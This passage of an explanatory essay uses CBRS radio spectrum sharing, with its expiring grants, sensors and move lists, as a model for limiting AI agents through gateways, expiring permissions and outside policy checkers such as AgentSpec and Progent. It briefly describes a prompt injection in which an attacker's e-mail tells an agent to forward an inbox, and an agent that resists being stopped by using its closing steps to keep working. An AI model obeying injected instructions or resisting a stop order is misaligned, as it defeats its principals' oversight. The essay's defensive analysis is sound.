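Path loss varies in ways no map captures, so the algorithm treats it as random. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who follow WInnForum's settings, draw 2,000 possible values and use the one that only 5 percent of them exceed. But two runs with different random draws can select different stations to suspend. To measure this effect, NIST generated 100 independent move lists for 22,000 simulated base stations around San Diego. It found that a margin of 1.5 dB, or about 40 percent in power, was enough to cover the differences when testing a SAS. Souryal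 and Nguyen, in *Deterministic Move Lists for Federal Incumbent Protection in the CBRS Band*, try to produce the same list every time. *Independent Calculation of Move Lists for Incumbent Protection* (2021) replaces the random draws with a mathematical bound on the total interference. Each SAS could then calculate its own list without information about its competitors' customers, but it would suspend slightly more stations than necessary.

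### The cost of caution

The Navy and the regulators had good reason to overestimate interference rather than underestimate it, because an underestimate could leave a radar unable to detect its targets. At first they overestimated it on a large scale, which prevented stations from transmitting even where they would have done no harm.

The neighbourhood around McKinney, an inland radar site, extended 416 km for the higher-power class of base station. To reproduce this figure, Papadopoulos and colleagues scattered imaginary base stations over the surrounding population, assuming that one person in five would be a customer and that each large station would serve 500 users. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, looked for the distance beyond which adding stations no longer changed the move list, and took the 95th percentile. The result was 448 km, close enough to confirm the method, though they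 warned that many of the assumptions behind it were overly conservative. The same method gave only 144 km for Hat Creek, even though its receiver is far more sensitive, because far fewer people live nearby and so the simulation placed fewer base stations there.

The assumptions changed in 2024. In *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024), NTIA, the agency that manages the federal government's own spectrum, asked the FCC to let the SASs use a less pessimistic model. The old model assumed that every base station transmitted at full load all the time. The new one assumes that a station transmits 80 percent of the time, because it must pause to listen, and that its network carries 20 percent of its maximum traffic. Multiplying the two gives 16 percent, so each station counts for about 8 dB less (10 log10(0.16) ≈ −8), and roughly six similar stations fit where one did before.

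The model also uses the median estimate of terrain loss instead of a cautious one, and adds typical clutter losses for antennas no higher than 6 metres and at least 250 metres from the protected area. Although no radio changed its behaviour, NTIA expected the number of people living outside the higher-power neighbourhoods to rise from 168 million to 240 million, including more than 4 million around Atlanta. A base station outside the neighbourhoods ordinarily never has to stop transmitting for a radar.

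The FCC approved the new model in July 2024, provided each SAS passes tests first. In Communications Daily's *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users* (2024), Richard Bernhardt of the wireless internet providers' association said the first rules were made to "overprotect" incumbents.

Experience partly supports him. Papadopoulos and colleagues reported in 2023 that incumbents had not complained of any interference since commercial service began in 2020. But the limits in that period came from a model that overstated interference by 8 dB or more, so the record shows that those limits were safe but not how far they could be relaxed. The 16 percent is also an average. Neighbouring networks often synchronise their pauses, and they all get busy during the same emergency or football match. If they reach full load together, the true total interference will be 8 dB above the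 one calculated from the average.

The losses from the years of caution are harder to measure. NTIA (2024) counted 46,583 new base stations during 2023 in counties that the protection areas affected, and 31,482 elsewhere. Operators evidently kept building in the affected counties, partly because so many Americans live near a coast. The greater loss was probably the uses that never began, such as those in factories that could not risk an unplanned interruption.

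### Quotas for agents

Most limits on agents today resemble those that online services have long placed on their customers. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given time, a spending cap limits the total money spent, and a computing quota restricts processor time or the amount of text a model may read and write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines all three, and its documentation describes limits on each business customer's requests per minute, text per minute and monthly spending. The limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, so starting more agents does not increase its allowance.

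The commonest rule for rate limits is the token bucket, which Anthropic also uses. (The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the fragments of text that also go by that name.) A bucket holds at most b permits and gains r new ones per second until it is full. Each request uses up one permit, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fails. In any period of t seconds an agent can send at most

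b + rt

requests, because at best it starts with a full bucket and uses every permit that arrives. With b = 20 and r = 1, an agent can send 80 requests in a minute, 20 of them at once.

A thousand such agents can send N(b + rt) = 80,000 requests in the same minute. A website that can answer 500 requests a second, or 30,000 a minute, would fail even if every agent stayed within its limit. This is the same problem as the thirty-second base station. Limiting each agent limits the total only if someone also controls the number of agents or lowers each agent's limit as the number grows. To serve a thousand agents steadily, the website would have to cut r to 0.5. It would also have to cut b, because otherwise 20,000 requests could arrive in the first second.

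Cutting everyone equally wastes capacity when most agents are idle. The CBRS process suggests a better division, where agents that need little get what they need and heavier users share the rest. Applying this to agents is an inference from the radio scheme, but it would need no new mathematics because networks already divide capacity in similar ways.

Measuring use is easier for the website than for the SAS, because the website can count the requests that reach it. The SAS has to predict how strong each base station's signal will be at a radar, because the radar does not report what it receives, and these predictions can be off by many decibels. The website needs no equivalent of the propagation model or of the 8 dB allowance for stations that may or may not be busy. It does need the identifiers discussed earlier to tell which requests belong together.

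The average load would be an even worse guide for agents than for radios. Thousands of shopping agents may run on the same model and watch for the same sale, and they will all act in the second it opens. For planning purposes, b then matters much more than r. (Agents that coordinate deliberately while each stays within its limit are a separate problem.)

The move list transfers less well. An overloaded website could refuse the heaviest user first, as a SAS does. But an agent that sends 1,000 requests a minute can split into twenty that send 50 each and drop to the bottom of the ranking. The website would have to rank principals instead of agents, and even then the heaviest user might be a library's archiving service whose work benefits everyone.

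### What automated visitors already cost

Wikipedia is the best-documented case of this kind of load. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, published in April 2025 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. Most of the growth came from automated programs that collect material for AI models.

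The foundation also found that bots made up about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. This is because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where serving them costs very little. People tend to read the same pages, but crawlers go through everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, and those requests have to travel to the main data centres.

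So the number of requests is a poor measure of the burden on a website, much as transmitted power is a poor measure of interference. In radio, path loss determines how much interference a given transmitted power causes. For a website, the equivalent factor is the resources needed to serve each request. A cached page needs few, just as a base station behind a mountain causes little interference. An aggregate limit for a website would then look much like the one in CBRS. The site's operator would multiply each agent's requests by the resources each request uses, add the results over all agents, and keep the total below the site's spare capacity. This too is an inference, not an existing rule.

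Peak use matters as well as total use. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on the Wikimedia Foundation's servers, and some of the foundation's connections filled up for about an hour. The foundation explained that bots had already used up much of the spare capacity it keeps for such surges.

Most of this traffic comes from crawlers that copy pages for training, which are simpler than agents pursuing a task for someone. Cloudflare, whose network serves a large share of websites, reported in its review of 2025 that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made an average of 4.2 percent of requests for web pages on its network. Visits that an AI system made in response to a user's question or instruction were a small part of this, but they grew more than fifteenfold during the year. These visits are the closest available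 measure of agents' load on websites, though they understate it because an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person.

### Harms that do not add up

The CBRS method depends on the fact that signals from unrelated transmitters add up as power, and ten picowatts interfere with a radar equally whether they come from a school or a factory. Regulators can therefore reduce a dispute among thousands of parties to one number at each place. They still have to choose the threshold, and the choice may be somewhat arbitrary, as with the 10 dB at Hat Creek, but they can calculate the rest.

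Most of the harm an AI agent can do cannot be measured in a common unit, as radio interference can. An agent might delete a company's records, send a customer's medical history to the wrong address or insult a supplier, and there is no way to convert these harms into one another. There is also no total below which they are tolerable, such as an acceptable number of leaked medical histories.

A risk score for each type of action would be a poor unit for limiting agents, because a point of risk does not correspond to any fixed quantity of damage, whereas a picowatt from any source displaces the same amount of a television signal. If the total score were capped, the limit would depend entirely on the judgement used to set the scores, and an agent could stay under it by doing one terrible thing and nothing else.

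The method does fit the four resources that agents share with other people:

| What the agent uses | Unit | Where someone can total it | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website's capacity | Server time or bytes | At the website | Whether the visit is worth serving |
| Computing | Processor time | At the computing provider | What the agent computes |
| Money | Dollars | At the bank or payment service | Whether the purchase is wise or lawful |
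| People's attention | Messages or minutes of reading | At each inbox | Whether a message is useful or fraudulent |

Server time and computing are the most like radio power, since a second of processor time takes up the same capacity whoever uses it. Spending can be added up exactly, but a cap on it mainly protects the principal. Attention fits the comparison least well of the four, because a hundred short messages take less time to read than one long contract, and people differ in how much they can tolerate. Still, limiting the total number of messages that all agents send to one inbox would prevent the worst overload, which a limit on each sender would not do.

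For harms that can't be measured in a unit, the older and cruder radio methods may be the better model. The white space contour bars devices from using the channel inside it at any power, without a calculation of how much damage they would do. A rule that an agent may not open the medical records works the same way.

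## Expiring permissions and orders to stop

A limit calculated at midnight can be wrong by noon if a naval ship has arrived. CBRS therefore makes every permission to transmit expire unless the SAS renews it. Permissions near the coast expire within minutes. The SAS can silence a base station simply by not renewing its permission.

### The life of a grant

*Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016), from the Wireless Innovation Forum (WInnForum), defines the messages between a base station and a SAS. WInnForum has revised it several times since, and its *CBRS Baseline Standards for Initial Certification (Release 1)* lists a March 2022 version as current. Google's documentation for its own SAS describes the same basic cycle of inquiry, grant and heartbeat.

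An inquiry is optional and does not bind the SAS, so another station may take the free frequencies before the first one requests a grant. If the SAS refuses a grant, it can suggest other terms. If it approves it, it returns an identification number, an expiration time, and the maximum interval between heartbeats. The terms of a grant never change, so a station that needs a different frequency or power has to get a new grant.

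The reply that approves the first heartbeat contains a second, much earlier expiry time for the permission to transmit. Each later approval extends it. If it passes without a new approval, the station must switch off its radio within 60 seconds. The SAS includes its own clock time in every message so that both sides count from the same moment.

The SAS can also answer a heartbeat with a suspension or a termination. A suspended station keeps its grant but stops transmitting, and it continues to send heartbeats until the SAS lets it transmit again. Radar is not the only reason for a suspension, since Google Cloud also suspends stations that are waiting for the nightly power calculation. A termination ends the grant, though the SAS may recommend another frequency in its reply. If the station's record of the grant does not match the SAS's, the station must stop transmitting at once and give up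 the grant.

WInnForum's protocol requires a station not to transmit when its permission is in doubt. A station giving up a grant must stop transmitting before it notifies the SAS, and it loses its permission even if the SAS rejects the message as faulty. After seven days without a successful heartbeat, the grant is void.

The station starts all these exchanges, and the SAS can only reply. The SAS therefore has to wait for the next heartbeat to order the station to stop. If the station's internet connection has failed, the order cannot arrive, and the station will stop transmitting only when its permission expires.

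### One radar, minute by minute

Suppose the factory with the private network is near a naval port, and its base station uses a channel between 3550 and 3650 MHz. A ship offshore switches on a radar that uses the same frequencies. According to the Wireless Innovation Forum (2025), the ESC must detect a radar within 60 seconds with 99 percent reliability. It then alerts the SAS, which already has a list of the stations that must stop using those frequencies.

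The CBRS rules in eCFR give the SAS 300 seconds from the alert to confirm that a station has suspended operation or moved to a free frequency. The station must obey an instruction from the SAS within 60 seconds. Phones and other end-user devices must obey an instruction from their station within 10 seconds. They must also stop if they can no longer decode the station's authorisation signal.

The SAS sets the expiry time of each permission to transmit. According to Google Cloud's *SAS - Extended Grant Reauthorization Feature* (2024), a station on these frequencies inside a protection area gets a four-minute permission, and Google suggests a heartbeat every 60 seconds. Four minutes plus the 60 seconds allowed for switching off makes 300 seconds, so even a station that renewed its permission just before the alert and then lost its connection will stop transmitting in time.

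With the longest delay at each step, and a SAS that makes its suspensions effective immediately, the sequence looks like this:

| Minutes after the radar switches on | Station in contact with the SAS | Station that lost contact just before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ESC alerts the SAS | The ESC alerts the SAS |
| 2 | A heartbeat reply brings the order to stop | Still transmitting on its last permission |
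| 3 | Radio off | Still transmitting |
| 5 | Silent | Permission expires |
| 6 | Silent | Radio off |

WInnForum also gives six minutes as the longest time between a radar starting up and the interference ending. A ship approaching at 30 knots travels less than 6 km in that time, so the delay matters little if its radar is already on when it comes into range. But if a crew switches on a radar in port, it could suffer interference for the whole six minutes.

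The factory's network does not have to stay down until the ship leaves. If another frequency is free, the SAS can recommend it in the same reply that suspends the station. The station then applies for a new grant and can transmit again after its first successful heartbeat.

### Finding ships whose positions are secret

The SAS would not need sensors if the Navy published the positions of its ships and the hours when their radars were on, but the Navy keeps this information secret. The CBRS rules forbid both the SAS and the ESC to store or disclose the movements or position of any federal system. They also forbid connections to military databases, with narrow exceptions, and require a non-governmental body to run the ESC. A sensor can work under these restrictions because a radar gives itself away by transmitting. The SAS learns only that a stretch of coast is active on certain frequencies.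 (An operator whose coastal stations all go silent together can guess the reason.)

Sensors also restrict the band's other users. A sensor cannot detect a distant radar if a base station next to it is transmitting strongly on the same frequency, so base stations have to reduce their power in the area around each sensor, which the industry calls a whisper zone. Ericsson's *Impact of TARDyS3 on CBRS commercial operations* lists these zones among the difficulties CBRS users face, along with suspensions when coastal protection areas become active. The FCC acknowledged in 2024 that it approved new sensors without considering their effect on nearby users, and asked whether it should consider how many people live in the affected area.

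Google and Federated Wireless, rival administrators that run the sensors, have also disagreed about how well the sensors work, and both had a commercial interest in the answer. Light Reading's *US government officially begins work on IIC for 5G* reports that Google officials called the sensor networks less than ideal. Federated Wireless's chief technology officer replied that Google was having "massive problems" with the newest parts of its own network.

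Military test ranges already use declarations instead of sensors. The Department of Defense manages their booking calendar, TARDyS3. According to the FCC (2023), the department developed it to replace a manual portal. A SAS reads the calendar at least every two minutes, and stations then have five minutes to clear the spectrum. A last-minute booking could therefore take seven minutes to clear the spectrum fully, slightly longer than when sensors detect a ship. But a range that books a day ahead has clear spectrum from the start. The FCC had to waive its ban on military connections before the SASs could read the calendar.

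*IIC for Time-Based Spectrum Sharing*, a proposal from NTIA, would extend this approach. Its "incumbent informing capability" would notify a central coordination system, in close to real time, when federal equipment was operating nearby. It could replace the ESC sensors, which the CBRS rules still relied on in June 2026. Declaring radar use would remove the need for whisper zones, but a crew that forgot to declare its radar would have no protection. The system would also hold a record of military activity, which would be a target for theft.

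### White space devices and faulty models

Television towers do not move, so a white space device needs less supervision than a CBRS station near a port. Wireless microphone users, who register the hours of an event, are the most likely to appear at short notice. The FCC had planned for databases to push an alert to devices when a channel became unavailable. In 2022 it dropped the alerts and instead required devices to check the database more often.

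A device that checks every T minutes learns of a change after T/2 minutes on average and T minutes at worst. With an hourly check, a new booking could have no effect for up to 60 minutes. Checking more often increases the load on the database. Ericsson counted about 300,000 CBRS base stations in January 2023. If every one sent a heartbeat each minute, the SASs would together receive 5,000 a second. At the 30-minute interval that Google suggests outside the protection areas, they would receive about 170 a second.

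A pushed alert is faster and creates no traffic until something changes. But a device that has lost its connection never receives the alert and keeps transmitting. If the device has to ask for permission, it can treat the lack of an answer as an order to stop.

To deal with faulty equipment, section 15.715(k) of the white space rules also requires that a database be able to refuse all channels to one device or to every device of a given model. Units of one model usually run the same software, so a fault that makes one of them transmit on the wrong channel probably affects the others. The FCC can stop them all without locating any of them, though each stops only when it next checks in. CBRS has no identical rule, but a SAS must refuse service to equipment that the FCC has not certified, and WInnForum's protocol has a blacklist for individual stations.

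### Silence as the default

Engineers call a device fail-silent if it stops when something goes wrong. Stopping is safe for these radios because interference ends when the transmission does, and the station can resume later with nothing to repair. Only the operator and its customers lose service in the meantime, and they accepted a secondary place in the band.

Their losses can still be serious. An ESC that cannot detect whether a radar is active must trigger protection as if it were. When Hurricane Idalia approached Florida in August 2023, Google expected power cuts to outlast the batteries in most of its sensors, which held 24 to 48 hours of charge. The resulting shutdown would have affected hundreds of base stations and perhaps tens of thousands of customers, many of whom relied on the service for news of the storm's dangers.

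The FCC's *Google LLC Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2023) let Google treat eleven protection areas as inactive while their sensors were cut off, until 13 September at the latest. Google had to activate the areas immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of Defense asked. The FCC had granted similar waivers for four earlier storms. Each waiver reversed the default, so that stations kept transmitting unless an official intervened.

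The National Football League has a waiver too. Its coaches talk to one another over CBRS during games, and they may keep doing so during a local internet outage if a SAS has already authorised the equipment. In exchange, the league must have a backup internet connection and send the FCC detailed reports.

Regulators have also relaxed the timing where no radar is at risk. NTIA (2023) notified the FCC in September that SAS administrators could begin extending the permission from 300 seconds to as long as 24 hours. According to RCR Wireless, this covers stations outside the neighbourhoods of the protection areas, and stations inside them that use only 3650 to 3700 MHz. Google chose six hours and said in 2024 that it had no plans to extend it further.

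All of these periods follow from one condition:

life of the permission + time to stop ≤ time the protected user can wait

For a coastal radar, this is 240 + 60 ≤ 300 seconds. Far inland, no radar needs the band, so the permission can last much longer. It still has to expire, partly because the president can order all transmissions in the band to stop in an emergency. That order has to take effect even at stations that have lost contact.

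### Credentials that run out

Software permissions can expire too. An application that uses OAuth 2.0 receives an access token to present with each request. The token usually stops working after a set time, often about an hour, and the application uses another credential to get a new token. An administrator can cut off an agent by refusing to renew its token, as with SPIFFE's short-lived certificates.

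Revoking a credential before it expires is harder. Many services check a token's digital signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but a revoked token keeps working at those services until it expires. If a service instead checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect at once, but a failure at the issuer stops every agent that depends on it.

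Renewing a token also involves a narrower check than a heartbeat. The server typically checks whether anyone has withdrawn the permission, but not whether a thousand other agents are overloading the same website. A gateway that checked conditions at the website before each renewal would be closer to the SAS. It could suspend an agent for ten minutes or redirect it to a less busy copy of the site, much as a SAS moves a station to another frequency. This design is inferred from the radio scheme rather than taken from an existing product.

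The rule for end-user devices also suggests a way to stop sub-agents. If the shop owner's fourteen unregistered sub-agents could work only while the first agent had a current permission, stopping the first agent would stop them too. The six with their own registrations would each need a separate order to stop, unless their permissions also depended on the first agent's.

### Fifteen hundred calls

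An agent that makes five calls a second to tools or websites makes 1,500 calls in 300 seconds, so a delay that suits a naval radar would be far too long for many agents. During that delay, a base station adds interference at a level the SAS has already capped, but each of the agent's calls can do something different, and any of them might be harmful.

If an agent makes r calls a second and its permission has T seconds left, it can make rT more calls after someone decides to stop it. Limiting an agent that makes five calls a second to ten more calls would require a permission that lasts no more than two seconds. A thousand such agents would need 500 renewals a second. If the permission expired before the next call, the agent would need a renewal for every call, and it would be simpler for the gateway to check each call.

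A permission could also expire after, for example, 100 calls or five minutes, whichever came first. A SAS doesn't need to count transmissions, because the interference depends on power and time. Counting an agent's calls would limit the damage even if the agent suddenly worked ten times faster.

A gateway that checks every call can enforce an order to stop before the next call, so the slowest step becomes deciding to give the order. The ESC needs up to a minute to recognise a radar, even though it looks for only one kind of event. If a person takes an hour to review a warning about an agent, the agent can make 18,000 calls in that time at the same rate.

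### Actions that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent, unlike stopping a transmitter, leaves its payments, messages and deletions in place. If the shop's agent orders samples from a fraudulent supplier, revoking the agent's credential a minute later prevents further purchases but does not recover the money.

One remedy is to put a delay between the agent's decision and its effect. Suppose it takes ten minutes to detect a bad payment and revoke the agent's permission. If the bank holds every payment for fifteen minutes, it can still cancel that one. The radio condition then becomes:

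holding time ≥ time to detect the problem + time to cancel the action

A merchant can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later, just as a CBRS grant reserves spectrum before the station may use it. An e-mail service can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month before erasing them.

The delay has to come before the irreversible step. In Cloudflare's example, an agent reads a database table and sends it to an outside address. Holding the transfer would help, but revoking the agent's access to the database afterward would not. Delays also make some tasks pointless, such as buying a concert ticket that will sell out in two minutes. If an action is irreversible and cannot wait, an expiring permission offers little protection, so someone has to approve the action in advance or rule it out, as with the ban on opening medical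 records.

### Stopping halfway

A base station that stops in the middle of a message does not harm the radar, so the SAS does not need information about what the station was doing. But an agent can cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment. For example, if an agent changing a traveller's flight cancels the old booking and its permission expires before it books the new one, the traveller has no seat on either plane.

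Databases have a partial solution called a transaction, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. If the program fails halfway, the database restores the earlier state. This works while all the changes are in one system, but the agent's own computer cannot restore a seat that the airline has since sold. The order of steps therefore matters more when the changes involve other companies' systems. If the agent books the new flight before it cancels the old one, an interruption leaves the traveller with an extra seat to pay for, which is usually easier to fix than having no seat.

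The CBRS distinction between suspension and termination may also be useful. A suspended agent could keep its record of the task and wait without starting anything new, while a terminated one would lose the task. In both cases, the gateway might allow a short list of closing steps, such as releasing a hotel room or restoring a file. Whoever sets the limits should draw up this list before the task begins, since an agent that resists being stopped could otherwise use the closing steps to continue working. A simple program could carry out the steps in the agent's place.

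Stopping when contact is lost is therefore a good default only for some tasks. An agent reading web pages can stop at any point, as a radio can. An agent moving a hospital's appointments to a new system needs a safe stopping point that someone has chosen beforehand. The FCC made a comparable judgement during the hurricanes, when it decided that a silent network would be more dangerous than a small risk to radar.

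### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can do the equivalent of refusing channels to a whole model of radio. An agent sends a request to those servers each time it needs to decide what to do next, so if the company refuses all requests for that model, every agent that relies on it stops at its next step. This works much faster than the white space rule because an agent may need the model every few seconds. Jobs the agent has already scheduled elsewhere, such as a batch of messages for the next morning, will still run.

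Withdrawing an AI model would also have much less uniform effects than shutting off a model of white space radio. Radios of one model all do roughly the same thing, and when they stop, their owners lose an internet link. Thousands of unrelated products may depend on one AI model, so withdrawing it because of fraud would also stop the hospital's appointments halfway. Some products switch automatically to a second model when the first is unavailable. The second may not have the same fault, but it would take over half-finished tasks and receive a surge of requests.

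No one can withdraw a model in this way once its developer has published it for download, because the copies run on their owners' computers without the developer's permission. Websites and payment services could still refuse agents that use the model, but they would have to rely on what those agents report about themselves. A white space radio depends on the database for its list of channels, whereas an agent on a private computer would depend on a database only if every service it used required it to.

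### Protecting people who have not registered

The ESC protects ships that have not notified the SAS. An agent can also affect people who have no connection with its principal and have not registered anywhere, such as the owner of a small website or someone whose inbox it fills. Their need for protection is much harder to detect, because they usually give off no signal before the harm occurs.

Radio has the same difficulty with equipment that only receives. Sensors cannot detect a receive-only satellite earth station, so its owner has to register it with the FCC every year to keep its protection under the CBRS rules. Television viewers do not register, but the database can protect them by assuming that someone is watching everywhere inside the TV station's contour.

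For a website, the gateway could act as the sensor. If a site that normally answers in 0.2 seconds starts to take two, the gateway could slow down every agent using the site until it recovers. The owner would not have to do anything, and no one would have to forecast how much traffic the site could bear. The gateway would sometimes react to a fault that agents didn't cause, but it could protect the site whenever the cause is uncertain, just as an ESC that can no longer monitor the sea defaults to protection. It would still miss a site overloaded by agents using many gateways, each sending only a little traffic.

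Website operators can also declare their needs, as the test ranges do. A server can answer a request with a standard code for "too many requests" and state how long the visitor should wait. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should leave alone, although visitors can ignore it. A gateway could make both binding on the agents behind it. It would then need to guard against false declarations, such as a shop claiming that its price list is overloaded to keep out agents that compare prices. This is a smaller worry with TARDyS3, where only federal users make bookings.

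Owners who have never heard of AI agents will not declare anything. By analogy with the television contour, their sites could have a low default limit on requests unless the owner asks for a higher one. That would protect a site's capacity without anyone having to detect a problem. It would not help a person whose address an agent has found and published, because a single request can be enough to cause the harm, and the first sign of trouble may be that person's complaint.

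## Keeping the limit outside the part that adapts

A SAS can switch off a transmitter only by sending a message that software inside the base station has to act on. An owner who wanted more range, or an intruder, might alter that software, so the CBRS rules also govern how manufacturers build the equipment and how it communicates with the SAS.

### What a certified radio must contain

The CBRS rules in eCFR require every transmitter used or marketed for the band to be of a type that the FCC has certified. The type must be able to carry out any order a SAS may give, which includes working on any frequency the SAS assigns, lowering its maximum power, and reporting signal strength and error rates. A laboratory can check each of these abilities because the list of possible orders is short.

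Base stations and phones must also have security features that stop unauthorised parties from modifying their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. The manufacturer's application must describe these features, name at least one approved SAS that the device will use, and affirm that the device follows that system's security methods. Manufacturers can choose the technique. A common one is to sign each firmware version cryptographically, so that the device will not start a version without a valid signature.

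The messages between these systems also need protection. A base station may get its limits only from a SAS run by an approved administrator, over a connection that prevents tampering. Otherwise an impostor could let a favored station transmit at higher power or order a competitor off the air. The same requirement covers the links between SASs and between the ESC and a SAS, where a forged radar alert could shut down base stations along a stretch of coast.

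Together these rules make it likely that an ordinary radio bought in a shop will obey the SAS. They do not restrain someone who builds a transmitter from parts, so the FCC has to find and fine that person. The rules also let manufacturers make the software that picks channels as elaborate as they like, provided it cannot rewrite the software that obeys the SAS.

### XG's planner and checker

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built radios around this separation in its XG (neXt Generation) programme in the 2000s. A strategy reasoner looked for good opportunities to transmit and proposed a frequency, power and time. A separate policy reasoner checked each proposal against rules written in a machine-readable language. It approved a proposal only if at least one rule allowed it and none forbade it. If a proposal lacked a necessary detail, such as a recent measurement of the channel, the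 policy reasoner could return the missing condition so the strategy reasoner could try again.

This arrangement reduces the difficulty that Chapin and Lehr found in testing adaptive radios. A regulator can test the checker thoroughly without testing the planner. The manufacturer can then improve the planner without seeking new approval, and a radio that moves to another country needs only a new set of rules. But the checker depends on its inputs, so if a faulty sensor reports an occupied channel as empty, the checker will approve a harmful transmission. CBRS instead puts much of the checking in the SAS, which has information about other stations that no single radio could collect.

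### From written rules to decisions

Someone still has to translate the regulator's text into rules that a program can apply. SPECTRA-GOV, a prototype released in September 2026 and described in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, divides the work into three layers. The first holds a registry of incumbents, with each one's band, location, tolerable interference, safety margin and responsible national authority. The second adds up the interference at each incumbent from every transmitter on overlapping frequencies and requires that:

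total interference ≤ incumbent's limit − safety margin

If the total is too high, the program suspends the largest contributors first, as a SAS does with its move list. The third layer suspends or revokes the transmitters' time-limited permissions.

For each pairing of a transmitter with an incumbent, the audit trail records how much interference the transmitter contributed, the total interference, the threshold in force, whether the transmitter would have complied on its own, and whether the program suspended it. An operator can therefore tell whether its transmitter caused a breach or only shared the band with the one that did.

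The prototype's designers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios in each of seven classes. The prototype protected incumbents in every scenario without overlapping frequencies and in 99.47 percent of those where most transmitters overlapped. Protection fell to 90 percent when the designers placed one strong transmitter within about 2 km of an incumbent and on the same frequency. In a separate comparison of 2,000 scenarios, suspending selected transmitters protected every incumbent and let 89.43 percent of the transmitters operate. A cruder rule, which shut out all transmitters whenever the total was too high, let 99.53 percent operate but protected incumbents 99.91 percent of the time. Fixed licences protected every incumbent and let about half of the transmitters operate.

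The incumbents' limits were test values, so these percentages do not predict how well real radars would fare. An earlier version of the prototype also reported 100 percent protection, but its scenarios never deliberately put a transmitter on a protected frequency. It also calculated distance by mixing degrees of latitude with units of altitude, so it applied its rule consistently to the wrong number. An audit trail makes such a mistake easier to find, but only if someone checks the inputs as well as the decisions.

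### Where an agent's actions can be checked

A language model by itself only produces text. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the software around the model turns it into an agent by listing the available tools in the prompt and specifying how to request each one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the software calls the tool and returns the result to the model. The software can therefore reject a request before calling the tool.

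A tool permission might let the shop owner's agent read suppliers' websites but not send e-mail. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment with only selected files and network connections, could keep the payroll out of the agent's reach. A gateway could pass the agent's first 100 requests to a supplier and refuse the next.

*guardscope* (2026) surveys products of this kind, including three from Microsoft. The Agent Governance Toolkit applies fixed rules to every tool call at a gateway. Foundry makes similar checks inside Microsoft's own agent service, both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds. Agent 365 routes registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy on each call.

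Computer scientists call the ideal version of such a check a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) defines it as a trusted component that handles every security-relevant event, stops any that violates a policy, and cannot be bypassed. XG's policy reasoner had the same role in a radio. For agents, preventing bypass is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A gateway for registered tools has no control over unregistered ones, and an agent with a general command line may be able to reach the network without calling a named tool.

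### The limits that commerce already imposes

Desai and Riedl argue that much of the external envelope already exists. Programs can affect one another only through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what information a request must contain and what the other program will return. The company behind an API decides which requests to honour, so an agent cannot buy anything unless the seller and the bank cooperate.

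In their main example, a historian asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have repeatedly raised their prices in response to each other, so the cheapest copy of a relevant book costs $24 million. (Amazon once listed a book about flies at such a price.) When the agent tries to buy the book, the seller's API contacts the card company's API, which declines the purchase because the price exceeds the historian's credit limit. This stops the purchase without requiring the agent to recognise that the price is absurd, and the agent reports that it failed.

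Desai and Riedl add that customers can set alerts for large purchases and contest a charge. Sellers and banks can also refuse all requests from an AI company whose agents cause too many returns, which gives the company a commercial reason to prevent errors.

The example supports Desai and Riedl's argument where errors are extreme, but a credit limit of $10,000 would still allow a mistaken purchase of $9,000. The safeguard also works because two large institutions have their own money at risk, and no such institution checks the emails an agent sends to strangers. For harms outside commerce, such as defamation, Desai and Riedl rely on training that makes models unlikely to produce harmful output. That may well help, but it puts the limit back inside the model, which is the part that adapts.

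### Rules for single actions

Two systems from 2025 show how an outside program can check what an agent is about to do. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names an event, a condition to test when it occurs, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, makes the agent wait for the user's approval. A rule can also stop the task, take a set action, or have a language model examine the situation again. This last response is weaker because it relies on the kind of system that the rule is supposed to restrain.

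Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run programs, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. For a simulated household robot, the tasks included pouring water on a laptop. They tested a self-driving system in eight situations where it had previously broken traffic laws.

The rules stopped every hazardous robot task. Without them, the robot completed 78.57 percent of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules reduced its success rate on safe tasks only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. The self-driving system obeyed the law in every run.

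The results for code were more mixed. The agents tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333. In 58 of the 422, the program didn't contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those gives a detection rate of about 91 percent. But on inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, about one in six. The results are also a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples instead, its rules caught 87.26 percent of the risky code but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations.

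*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different danger, prompt injection. An agent reading its principal's e-mail may find an attacker's message telling it to forward the whole inbox, and the model can mistake that message for part of its task. A Progent rule allows or forbids the use of a tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule may allow the agent to send Slack messages only to the user's own account. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. XG combined its rules in the same way.

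A fixed list would be too narrow for many tasks, because the agent may only discover what it needs along the way. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the work proceeds. Another program, called a solver, compares the old and new policies mathematically. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

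A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

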